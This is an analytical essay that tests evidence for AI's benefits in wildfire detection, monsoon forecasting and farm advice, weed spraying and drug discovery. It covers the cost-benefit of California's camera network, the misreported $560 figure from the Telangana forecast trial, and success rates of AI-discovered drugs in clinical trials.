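From 1995 to 2005, long before AI cameras, firefighters put out more than 97% of US wildland fires almost immediately, while they were very small, according to research cited by Plantinga et al. (2022) in *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management*. If that rate held for the 915 fires that the cameras found first in 2025, about 27 would have escaped, meaning they would have outgrown the first crews' efforts. Cameras can save a great deal only on those 27, and some of them would have escaped however early the alert came. Fires that start unseen may escape more often than average, so 27 could be too low. Cal Fire's goal is to hold 95% of fires to 10 acres, and a 5% escape rate would mean about 46 escaped fires.

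Stories about single fires usually guess at what would have happened without the AI. Mori (2026) reports in *The first five minutes* that crews held the Trotter Fire in Kern County to 52 acres in 2023, and that the network's founder, Neal Driscoll, estimates it might have spread to nearly 4,000 acres without the AI. Driscoll may be right, but nobody can check his estimate, and Mori wrote the article for Microsoft, which supports the network.

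The most careful study of whether faster reporting saves money comes from Alberta. Huang and Wichmann (2024), in *Machine learning estimates on the impacts of detection times on wildfire suppression*, used the province's records of fires from 2015 to 2020 to estimate how much an hour's delay between ignition and report adds to the cost of fighting a fire. A simple comparison of early and late reports could mislead. Hot, windy weather makes fires expensive and may also change how soon people see them. They therefore used two equations:

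$$
Y_i = \beta D_i + g(X_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad D_i = m(X_i) + \mu_i
$$

$Y_i$ is the logarithm of the cost of fire $i$, $D_i$ is the delay in hours, and $X_i$ is the weather, vegetation, terrain and fire season. The functions $g$ and $m$ can take any shape. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ and $\mu_i$ are the variation that these conditions and the delay don't explain, and $\beta$ is the effect of an hour's delay.

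The method, called double machine learning, uses two random forests, models that each average the predictions of many decision trees. One predicts each fire's cost from its conditions, and the other predicts its delay from the same conditions. The analysts subtracted these predictions from the actual values and tested whether fires with unexpectedly long delays also had unexpectedly high costs. To guard against fitting noise, they trained the forests on half the fires, did the subtraction on the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure with 400 random splits.

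Each hour less delay cut firefighting costs by about 0.25%. For a fire of 4 to 40 hectares, which cost C$148,458 on average, that is a saving of C$416. Delays averaged 10 to 12 hours, so removing them would have saved only about 3%. Huang and Wichmann conclude that savings on firefighting alone don't justify spending on faster detection.

The study leaves out most of the harm people hope early detection will prevent. It doesn't count lost homes, deaths or smoke, and it covers only fires that ended up at 40 hectares or less, because larger ones were too few and too varied for the method. In 2019, 21 fires of more than 200 hectares accounted for 88% of the C$282 million the province spent fighting fires, and a single fire accounted for half.

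Huang and Wichmann also compared fires only within classes of final size. If a fire grew from a tenth of a hectare to thirty because nobody saw it, the method compares it only with other fires of 4 to 40 hectares, and so misses the main way delay could raise costs. They answer that delay didn't predict final size in their data, but this is weak reassurance. A few giant fires dominate the total area burned, so random variation could easily hide a real effect. Fast-growing fires also make more smoke and get reported sooner, which would hide the damage that delay does. The model also treats every hour of delay as equally important, although delays in the data ran up to 28 days and the first hour probably matters far more than the hundredth.

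Their narrow finding probably holds in California too. If the 915 early alerts of 2025 each gained 45 minutes, as in Arizona, and every fire cost as much as one in Alberta's 4-to-40-hectare class, the total saving would be about C$285,000, far below Cal Fire's $4 million a year. The finding about fire size applies less well to California. Alberta's Forest Protection Area is mostly boreal forest with about a million people, while California has dry brush, strong winds and many more homes near the edge of wild land.

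A mathematical model points the other way from Alberta's data on size. *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024) treats a fire as units that multiply or die out at random while firefighters remove some of them. Each simulated fire starts with 10 units and escapes if it reaches 50. In these simulations, prompt, modest firefighting prevents more escapes than a much larger effort that arrives late, and even an aggressive response helps only a little after a long delay. This explains why minutes could matter, but the size of the effect depends on the growth rates put into the model.

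*AI for climate change adaptation* (Anguelov, 2025) examines Cal Fire's records from 2013 to 2023. Detection became faster with AI, but crews did not contain fires sooner, and the area burned went up. Anguelov attributes the increase to climate change. A before-and-after comparison can't test that explanation or show that the cameras failed, since the fires might have been worse without them. The AI alerts also began only in 2023, the last year of the data. Any improvement in later data could come from extra firefighters, because Cal Fire grew from about 8,500 positions in 2019 to about 14,000 in 2026. A better test would compare areas with and without the alerts in the same season. This was briefly possible in 2023, when the pilot began in six of Cal Fire's 21 command centres.

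NOAA, the US weather agency, has software that searches images from its geostationary satellites for new fires. During an outbreak in Oklahoma, it was the first to detect 19 fires. WDRB, a television station, reported a preliminary analysis which found that rapid response to those fires probably saved more than $850 million of property. NOAA compared this with the cost of developing the software, which was under $3 million. The comparison counts everything the firefighters saved as a benefit of satellite detection, as though nobody else would have reported the fires in time. It also leaves out the cost of the crews and the satellites.

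Earlier information may raise spending. In the cautious scenarios of *A cost-benefit analysis of WildFireSat, a wildfire monitoring satellite mission for Canada*, costs such as overtime and hired aircraft are as likely to rise as to fall. They can rise even in the optimistic scenario if better data leads managers to fight more fires.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up wildfire detection, but little evidence that faster detection reduces the area burned. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that researchers were still assessing how effective detection technologies are.

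### How many escaped fires the cameras must prevent

When the size of a benefit is unknown, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to cover the cost. If the network costs $C$ a year and preventing one escaped fire is worth $V$, it has to prevent $C/V$ escaped fires a year.

The Alberta data gives a rough value for $V$. One fire took half of the 2019 budget. The other 20 fires over 200 hectares cost an average of about C$5.4 million (about US$4 million) each to fight, and including the most expensive fire raises the average to about US$9 million. The table also includes a low value of $1 million and rounds the number of fires up to a whole number.

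| Yearly cost of the network | Escapes to prevent if each is worth $1m | $4m | $9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m (Cal Fire's contribution only) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $31m (all 1,240 cameras at Cal Fire's rate) | 31 | 8 | 4 |
| $62m (all 1,240 cameras at Pano AI's fee) | 62 | 16 | 7 |

The middle row is the most realistic. At $4 million a fire, the cameras must prevent 8 escapes a year. If about 27 of the fires they found first would otherwise have escaped, that is nearly a third of them.

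Whether they do is uncertain. Dryad Networks' *The Economic Costs of Wildfires in California* quotes a report in which responding an hour faster makes large fires 16% less frequent. Dryad sells fire sensors, and the figure concerns the time between detection and the first crew's arrival, so it is at best a stand-in for the effect of earlier detection. If it held, a 45-minute gain would prevent about 12% of the 27 escapes, or roughly three a year. Preventing each one would have to save more than $9 million for the network to pay for itself at the middle cost, or a little over $1 million at Cal Fire's own cost.

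These values include only firefighting. At the official U.S. value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, preventing one expected death a year would cover nearly half of the $31 million, and saving homes would add more. California's network therefore probably pays for itself, but the margin depends on a few bad fires that may not happen in a given year. A network on the same terms where few people live would be less likely to pay for itself.

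Some defenders get a much larger number by assuming that the cameras stop a catastrophe. Live in the Future compares the cost of the network with the more than $250 billion in losses from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, and finds that preventing one such disaster would pay for the network for more than 10,000 years. But those fires started near people who reported them almost at once, and hurricane-force winds spread them faster than crews could respond. A fair calculation multiplies the loss by the chance that the cameras would have prevented it, which in this case was close to zero.

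### Spending the money on prescribed burning instead

A detection network that pays for itself could still be a poor choice if the same money would prevent more damage elsewhere. The main alternative is fuel treatment, which means thinning vegetation or deliberately burning it in mild weather to leave less fuel for later wildfires. GAO lists how to balance detection with clearing vegetation as an open policy question.

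If a prescribed burn costs $1,000 an acre, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, the $31 million for the cameras would treat 31,000 acres a year. If each treatment worked for ten years, a steady programme would keep 310,000 acres safer. To match 8 prevented escapes a year, it would have to prevent one escape a year for about every 39,000 acres.

Treating vegetation and detecting fires early fail in different circumstances. A treated hillside helps only if a fire reaches it before the vegetation grows back, and a prescribed burn makes smoke and can escape. But treatment slows a fire that nobody noticed, and it can still help when every crew is busy elsewhere. Early detection covers far more land, but it needs a crew that can reach the fire. It also leaves the unburned vegetation in place for the next fire, so some of the damage it prevents is only postponed.

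Evidence for fuel treatment has the same weakness as evidence for cameras. Until recently, records of where crews had treated land, how fires then spread and what they destroyed were scarce or scattered, so researchers relied on simulations or local case studies. They also had to separate the effect of treatment from the effects of weather, terrain and firefighting. Burning is the older method, but that doesn't show it works better than cameras.

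The two measures don't exclude each other, and the whole camera network costs less than 1% of Cal Fire's $4.9 billion budget at the middle estimate. But the decision is also about where to spend the next dollar, and each new camera probably adds less than the early ones, which went up where they could see the most. In a WBUR article republished by Connecticut Public, Hannah Kerner, an Arizona State University researcher who uses AI to predict fire risk, argues that work on the ground, such as dealing with Maui's invasive grasses, shouldn't wait for better detection.

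AI can help with that work too, by finding the places where thinning or burning would do the most good. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, uses satellite analysis to find vegetation that threatens its power lines. Scientific American reported that ignitions suspected to have been triggered by vegetation fell by nearly 50% from 2024 to 2025. There was no comparison group, so the drop could partly reflect the weather or an unusually bad 2024.

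## Check that the evidence belongs to the system credited with it: forecasts and advice for farmers

Strong evidence of a benefit can come from a different system than the one credited with it. For example, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits "an AI weather forecasting system" in Telangana, a state in southern India, with leading some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and others to "reap net savings of as much as $560 per farmer". Telangana Today left out "as much as" in its headline, *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026).

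This claim is based on a randomised trial, which is better evidence than anyone has for wildfire cameras. But the researchers describe a forecast that used no machine learning, and the $560 is an uncertain estimate for one third of the farmers.

### Where the $560 comes from

According to Telangana Today, the World Bank cited a 2025 study in Medak and Mahbubnagar districts. Five economists ran a trial of monsoon forecasts there in 2022 and have revised their paper several times since. The World Bank's two figures match those in the February 2024 draft, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues.

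In that draft, "net savings" means savings minus debts. The average farmer without the forecast owed about $1,040 more than they had saved. Among farmers who had expected an early monsoon and learned that it would come later, the forecast improved this balance by $566, mostly because they borrowed less. Their profits from farming fell by $1,225, and they scored worse on a depression questionnaire. The 34% increase in spending came from other farmers, who had expected a late monsoon and learned that it would come sooner.

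The $566 estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is $295, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −$13 to $1,144. The result was not statistically significant after the economists adjusted for testing several outcomes.

The estimate shrank in a later draft, *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). Across all farmers offered the forecast, net savings rose by $184, which could easily be due to chance. For those who had expected an early monsoon, an appendix gives an increase of $422. That figure is scaled up to allow for farmers who turned the forecast down, and it is not statistically significant either.

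IGC, a research centre for economic growth in poorer countries, correctly tied the $560 to over-optimistic farmers who had cut their debts, but other retellings changed the findings further. Down To Earth's *Study looks into farmers' behaviour based on forecast information* reported that four in seven of these farmers newly owned a business and that their business profits almost doubled. In the 2024 draft, ownership rose by 5 percentage points, from 14%, and business profits rose by 47%, and neither increase is statistically significant. EPIC India, part of a University of Chicago energy institute, carried an account in which one group of farmers cut their costs by a third, when that group had spent a third more.

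The University of Chicago, where most of the economists work, has also said that forecasts nearly doubled farmers' incomes. If that statement is based on this trial, neither draft supports it. The largest gain in farm profit in the 2025 draft is about $500, or 47%, for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and escaped that year's floods. That gain is not statistically significant. The World Bank had less excuse than a newspaper for its mistake, because it helped fund the trial and employed one of the five economists.

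### How the forecast worked

The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Its method, which dates from 2016, uses temperature and humidity in the months before the monsoon to identify a "tipping point" after which the rains begin in a particular region. It predicts the date about 40 days ahead. Burlig and colleagues call the method statistical and mention no machine learning in it. They used machine learning only to analyse the results, training random forests to predict which farmers would gain most.

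Few readers of a 2026 report called *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* would expect "AI" to include every statistical method fitted to past data. A defender of the World Bank could argue that such methods are a simple kind of AI, and the Bank's definition of predictive AI, which covers AI that "forecasts outcomes or assigns scores from data", is broad enough to include them. But a definition that broad would also include a trend line in a spreadsheet.

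The forecast was good, whatever its label. In tests on the years 1965 to 2015, it came within a week of the true onset 73% of the time. That figure needs a baseline, because guessing the average date every year would sometimes be right too. The onset date in Telangana has a standard deviation of about 20 days, so if the dates follow a bell curve, that guess would be within a week in only 27% of years. Dates within a single district vary less, by about a week and a half, and the same guess would be within a week about half the time. Forecasters call the improvement over such a guess "skill".

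### What the trial found

Farmers in Telangana must decide how much land to sow and with which crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late onset shortens the growing season and lowers yields, more for cotton than for rice.

In May 2022 the economists randomly assigned 250 villages. They offered the forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and nothing in the other 100. About 1,240 households took part. Interviewers first asked each farmer to spread ten beans across a calendar to show when they expected the rains. They then told farmers in the forecast villages that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, which is about average. The monsoon started within that period.

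The economists' model assumes that farmers combine what they already believe with what the forecast tells them. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the rule for doing this is

$$
\text{new belief} = (1-w)\times\text{old belief} + w\times\text{forecast}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_f^2}
$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the farmer's own uncertainty in days and $\sigma_f$ is the error the farmer expects in the forecast. A farmer who is unsure by 14 days and trusts the forecast to within 7 gives it a weight of 0.8. If the same farmer thinks it could be 21 days out, the weight falls to 0.3. In the trial, the gap between what farmers believed and the true date was 26% smaller in the forecast villages, so they moved towards the forecast without fully adopting it.

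Since everyone received the same date, its effect depended on what each farmer had expected. The 2025 draft gives these differences from farmers with similar expectations and no forecast:

| What farmers had expected | What the forecast told them | Land sown | Spending on inputs | Farm profit | Farm profit, no flood losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | Later, so a worse season | −22% | −9% | −$401 | −$341 |
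| Average monsoon | Much as expected | −3% | −4% | −$119 | −$96 |
| Late monsoon | Earlier, so a better season | +21% | +31% | −$65 | +$498 |

The evidence that farmers changed their behaviour is convincing, because the early and late groups moved in opposite directions, as the model predicted, and the gap between them is far too large to be chance. The evidence on profits is much weaker. None of the profit figures is statistically significant at the 5% level, and heavy floods in July destroyed crops that farmers had planted in response to good news. The last column covers only the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, a comparison the economists had not planned. They had also meant to split farmers into two groups but switched to three when the forecast turned out to be average, though they report that other ways of splitting them give similar results.

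The economists measured welfare with an index that combined food and other consumption, assets, livestock and net savings. The forecast raised the index by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a household from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The clearest gain was in food, on which families spent 7% more, or $0.87 per person per month. For a household of five, that comes to about $52 a year if the increase lasted all year. This gain from very cheap information looks real but is small, a tenth of the World Bank's figure.

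The forecast's average value can't be estimated from one season. The 2022 monsoon was ordinary, so farmers who expected an ordinary year learned little. In an unusually late or early year, many more of them would have expected the wrong timing, and the gain could have been larger.

### The forecasts that did use machine learning

In 2025, three years after the trial, India sent AI monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers at less than half a cent each, according to the Innovation Commission, a University of Chicago body that promotes new technology for farming and food security. J-PAL, a network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* that the trial helped persuade officials to expand forecasting.

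The 2025 forecasts blended two machine-learned weather models with historical rainfall data. NeuralGCM, from Google, solves the physical equations for large movements of air and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as cloud formation. The other model, from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, learned to predict the weather from decades of past weather. Historical onset dates help because any weather model becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts, and beyond some point the usual date is a better guide. Forecasters test whether a blend has skill by running it on past years that the models did not learn from and comparing the results with a guess from the historical dates alone.

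The monsoon's northward progress stalled in 2025, which made the season a hard test. The forecast predicted this pause, and the Innovation Commission reports that farmers had received no other forecast of it. A guess based on the usual dates would have missed it. Predicting the pause is good evidence of accuracy, though from a single year.

There is less evidence on how the messages affected farmers. The organisers used focus groups and compared different wordings to make sure farmers understood the messages. They went to 38 million recipients and no randomly chosen group was left out for comparison, so an effect on harvests or incomes would be hard to detect.

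Even so, the programme was almost certainly worth its cost. At half a cent each, 38 million messages cost at most $190,000. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) lists four randomised trials, apart from the Telangana one, in which forecasts earned or saved farmers between $5 and $141 each. If a message is worth $5 to a farmer who uses it, 38,000 farmers, or one in a thousand, had to use it to cover the cost of sending. The cost of preparing the forecast would raise that number, but probably not enough to change that conclusion.

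### When evidence from one forecast applies to another

A farmer deciding what to plant has no reason to care whether a forecast date came from a neural network or a statistical rule. If two forecasts give the same information, equally early and equally accurately, evidence that one helps farmers is evidence that the other does too. The World Bank could therefore have argued honestly, without the $560 figure, that accurate monsoon forecasts help farmers, that AI can now produce them for many more places, and that similar gains are likely.

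A forecast has to be accurate where the farmer lives. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, found that farm investment, migration and wages responded to forecasts in the parts of India where the forecasts had skill. Telangana was among the places where the Potsdam method worked best, so results from there may not apply to a district where a newer model's forecasts are little better than going by the calendar.

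The systems also differ in how far ahead they forecast. The Potsdam forecast came about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to rent land or choose a different crop. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes a newer service that uses an AI-enabled model from India's weather agencies to forecast up to four weeks ahead. That is still useful for deciding when to sow, but farmers will already have made some decisions by then. This service may also explain why a trial in Telangana was credited to AI.

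How the forecast is delivered could make a larger difference. In the trial, interviewers visited farmers on behalf of ICRISAT, a crop research institute that had worked in the area for decades, and showed them a sheet with the forecast's record. Farmers would probably give a lower weight $w$ to a text message from an unfamiliar sender. In one earlier trial, forecasts changed nothing, possibly because farmers were receiving up to a hundred messages a month about prices, weather and crops. Trust could also grow over several good seasons, in which case a one-season trial would underestimate the forecasts' effect.

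The trial also took place mostly in villages with little irrigation, where farmers depend on the rains. Farmers with wells would gain less. If millions of households planted more cotton, the price might fall and some of the gain would pass to buyers. A trial of a few hundred villages can't measure this effect, because the extra cotton from about 500 households doesn't change the price.

If an older method would have given farmers nearly the same date for the monsoon's onset, the benefit due to AI is smaller than the benefit of the forecast. In Telangana an older method existed, but its forecasts reached hardly any farmers. Fewer than 10% got weather information from the government or its farm advisers. India's official onset forecast covered only Kerala, on the country's south-western tip, and is almost no help in predicting the onset elsewhere. In regions with no other accurate forecast,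 the whole gain can be credited to a machine-learned model.

### Why these models are cheap to run

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them every few minutes of simulated time. A fifteen-day forecast takes thousands of these steps on a supercomputer. A machine-learned model is trained on past weather to predict the typical results of those movements, so it can advance six or twelve hours per step.

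ECMWF has reported that its AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its conventional one. NOAA has reported that a 16-day forecast from its own AI model takes 0.3% of the computing its conventional model needs.

The absolute energy use is small too. GenCast takes eight minutes per forecast on one chip, so a set of fifty takes 6.7 hours. If the chip and its share of cooling draw 500 watts, which is a generous guess, the set uses 3.3 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in under two hours. Running the set twice a day would use about 2,400 kilowatt-hours a year, a little less electricity than a typical British home uses.

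These figures cover only the electricity used for each additional forecast. The AI models were trained on decades of weather records that conventional models helped to reconstruct, and most still start each forecast from a conventional system's estimate of the current atmosphere, based on satellite and weather-station data. ECMWF therefore runs both kinds of model. Electricity use is still no reason to oppose AI forecasts, because ECMWF's AI model adds only slightly to its total for now, and the savings go mainly to others, such as a weather service in a poor country that can now run a good global model without a supercomputer.

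### Spraying only the weeds

Targeted spraying produces its result much more directly than a forecast does. Cameras along the sprayer's arm photograph the ground as the machine moves, a vision system tells weeds from crops, and the machine opens only the nozzles above weeds. A conventional sprayer would have covered the whole field, so the machine's record of what it left unsprayed shows how much herbicide it saved.

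John Deere, which makes one such system, reported that its customers used 59% less herbicide on average in 2024. This figure is for the right system, but it comes from the seller. Farmers also save far more herbicide on clean fields than on weedy ones, and those with clean fields have the most reason to buy the machine.

Using less herbicide doesn't always raise a farm's profit. Suppose herbicide costs $20 an acre and the equipment adds $25,000 a year to the farm's costs. A 59% saving is then worth $11.80 an acre, so the farm needs about 2,100 acres to break even. Any weed the cameras miss can set seed and cost the farmer more the next year. But neighbours benefit from less herbicide in streams, and the farmer's accounts leave that out.

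### Farm advice from chatbots

Forecasts and sprayers are predictive or specialised systems. Advice is the farm use that depends most directly on LLMs, and the need for it is large. Guidelines from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization call for one farm adviser for every 500 to 2,000 rural people. The World Bank reports that one adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers in Nigeria, and that one in India serves about 5,000. For many farmers, the alternative to a chatbot is a general radio message or a neighbour's advice.

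The systems that the World Bank describes combine several kinds of AI. Predictive models estimate pest risk or fertiliser needs from satellite images, soil records and weather. A search program retrieves relevant passages from a library of farming advice. An LLM turns the estimates and passages into an answer. Speech recognition and translation let a farmer ask by voice, in their own language, on a basic phone. The farmer can also ask follow-up questions, which a recorded message doesn't allow.

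One such service, iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, reached 200,000 plots in seven African countries within a year of its launch. Its users harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who didn't use it, and early assessments put their profits at 2.7 to 4.7 times the previous level. The World Bank warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers, or have more money for seed and fertiliser. If they would have harvested 1.3 times as much as their neighbours anyway, the service raised their harvests by 8% to 46%, rather than 40% to 90%. The profit figures compare users with their own earlier profits, so they could also reflect a good season or a higher crop price.

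A more useful comparison comes from Ethiopia, where a programme of CGIAR, an international group of farm research centres, gave more than 50,000 farmers fertiliser advice for their own plots in place of a standard recommendation. Their wheat yields rose by 38%. But the new advice differed from the old in being tailored to each plot, which a predictive model can do and a printed card can deliver, so the result doesn't show what a conversation with an LLM adds. Neither does the success of Nuru, a phone app that beat farm advisers at recognising diseased leaves, because image recognition is a predictive task, and a correct diagnosis doesn't save a crop by itself.

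The benefit a chatbot adds depends on the cheaper services it would replace. PxD (2026), a non-profit that advises small farmers, served 46.4 million people in 2025 at an average of $0.58 each. It estimates benefits of 12 to 19 times the cost, based on its own programme in the Indian state of Odisha. At the average cost, that implies gains of roughly $7 to $11 per user a year, in line with the randomised trials of forecasts. Claims that a chatbot multiplies farmers' profits are far outside that range and need much better evidence than a comparison of users with their neighbours.

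A trial could measure the LLM's contribution by giving some villages the chatbot, others the same recommendations as recorded messages, and others nothing. The LLM's contribution would be the difference in results between the first two groups. It should include losses as well as gains, since a fluent but wrong answer about a pesticide dose can ruin a crop, and a farmer with no adviser to ask is unlikely to notice the error in time.

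## Value a benefit that has not arrived: drug discovery

The Telangana trial measured gains that farmers had already received, but most of the health gains people expect from AI drug discovery are years away. Many will never come, because most drugs that enter human trials fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is a psoriasis pill, which the FDA should rule on in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

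The value of such gains today depends on how likely they are, when they would arrive, how large they would be, and what chemists and doctors would have achieved without AI.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, typically a protein whose activity helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, and adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison the patient. After tests in cells and animals, the company tries the drug in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests it in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and regulators then review the results. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites estimates that the whole process can take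 15 years and cost $2.6 billion per approved drug.

Before clinical trials, AI can help by searching genetic data and scientific papers for targets, predicting a target's shape so that chemists can see where a molecule might bind, and proposing molecules and estimating their properties before anyone makes them. It could also help choose patients for a trial. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 40 points in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is only 10 points, and a small trial could easily miss it. Software that used blood tests to identify the patients who benefit would make the effect obvious. But researchers would also have to validate the blood marker in clinical trials, as *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* points out.

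The best evidence of a speed-up is for the work before trials. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with generative AI, says in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, roughly one and a half to three years less than the industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. The figure is the company's own and depends on when it counts a project as started. A conference paper from 2026 found that AI drug companies took a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first human trial, though that includes the time spent building the company and its software.

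Peter Coveney, a computational scientist, argues that choosing a drug candidate was never the main obstacle. Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* reports that AI has barely changed how long trials take or how often they fail.

### What a better success rate would mean

A drug reaches patients only if it passes every stage, so its chance of approval is the product of the success rates:

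$$
P(\text{approval}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_{\text{review}}
$$

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the industry's success rates for 2014 to 2023 as 47.3% for Phase 1, 28.0% for Phase 2, 55.0% for Phase 3 and 91.8% for regulatory review, which multiply to 6.7%. An earlier edition of the analysis, covering 2011 to 2020, had rates of about 52%, 29%, 58% and 91%, which multiply to the 7.9% that people still often quote.

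The discussion of AI focuses mostly on two improvements, a Phase 1 success rate of about 85% and a Phase 2 rate of 40%. The table applies them to the newer rates and shows how many drugs must enter each phase for every one that regulators approve.

| Success rates | Chance of approval | Drugs entering Phase 1 per approval | Entering Phase 2 | Entering Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, 2014–2023 | 6.7% | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
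| Phase 1 at 85% | 12.0% | 8.3 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase 2 at 40% | 9.6% | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 17.2% | 5.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

On the older rates, the Phase 1 improvement alone gives 12.9% and the Phase 2 improvement alone gives 10.9%.

The better Phase 1 rate saves only Phase 1 trials, which are the smallest, even though it looks like the larger gain. Companies would still have to run seven Phase 2 trials for each approved drug. A better Phase 2 rate would save trials in both phases. It would also mean something different about AI, because Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Phase 2 results therefore depend on how well researchers understand the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* draws the same distinction.

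### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues made the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies founded around AI, they found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. Phase 1 trials had succeeded for 21 of the 24 with results, and Phase 2 trials for 4 of the 10 with results.

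These samples are small. A 95% confidence interval for the Phase 1 rate runs from about 68% to 97%, which is still well above the industry's 47%. For Phase 2 it runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether AI drugs do better than the industry's 28%. If they were no better, four or more successes out of ten would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

Comparing 40% with 28% may also favour AI unfairly. Chancellor counted each combination of drug and disease separately, so a drug that fails against four cancers and works against a fifth counts as four failures and one success. Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs, and considered 40% in line with the industry's past record. So the data doesn't support the claim that AI improves Phase 2 success rates.

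The Phase 1 advantage is probably real, but AI may not be the cause. In their review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most AI programmes work on established biology, with chemistry that was unlikely to cause safety problems. Company policy also affects the success rate. Chancellor reports that the industry's Phase 1 rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, because companies now look for early signs of benefit in Phase 1 and stop weak drugs there. A small company with one or two drugs has good reason to continue to Phase 2. If that explains some of the 21 successes, those drugs will fail in Phase 2 instead, and the 12.0% in the table is too high. In AI's favour, about half the studies were in cancer, where drugs have only a 4.7% chance of approval.

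The latest count, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, is 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 60 had completed Phase 1 and only 8 had completed Phase 2. A drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it, so these numbers can't be used to update the success rates. Other trackers count more than 170 drugs, because no regulator defines what makes a drug "AI-discovered".

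Several prominent drugs have already failed, for different reasons:

- DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered trials in 2020 and is often called the first AI-designed drug to do so. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1, although it appeared safe.
- BEN-2293, BenevolentAI's eczema drug, was safe in a trial of 91 adults but reduced neither itch nor inflammation.
- VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, missed its goal in an early trial. A blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen.
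- SGR-2921, a cancer drug from the software company Schrödinger, caused two deaths in Phase 1.
- REC-994, Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, shrank them in 50% of patients on the high dose, against 28% on placebo. Recursion still dropped it in May 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes this to limited efficacy.

The failure of REC-994 is the most useful one to remember when a company announces a promising Phase 2 result.

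### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the strongest claim to be an AI drug. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until the patient can't breathe properly. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule came from generative AI.

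In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo. (A summary of a 2025 conference gives the gain as 188 ml, which is probably a mistake.)

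Each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the confidence interval for the placebo group as −116.1 to 75.6 ml. If results in the drug group varied as much, the interval for the 119 ml difference would run from about −17 to 254 ml, so chance could explain the whole difference. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. Other experimental drugs for the disease also had encouraging early trials. *ERS Congress 2025* reports that patients on buloxibutid, which researchers do not present as an AI drug, gained 23 ml over 36 weeks while controls lost 114 ml.

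The first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial took the drug in September 2026. About 320 patients in China will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results should come in October 2029. Across the industry, a drug entering Phase 3 has about a 50% chance of approval. Rentosertib's chance is probably lower, because drugs usually enter Phase 3 with more evidence than a 12-week trial in 71 people. Its added value also depends on the existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone. They have limited benefits and unpleasant side effects, but Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* notes that they are about to become cheaper as their patents expire.

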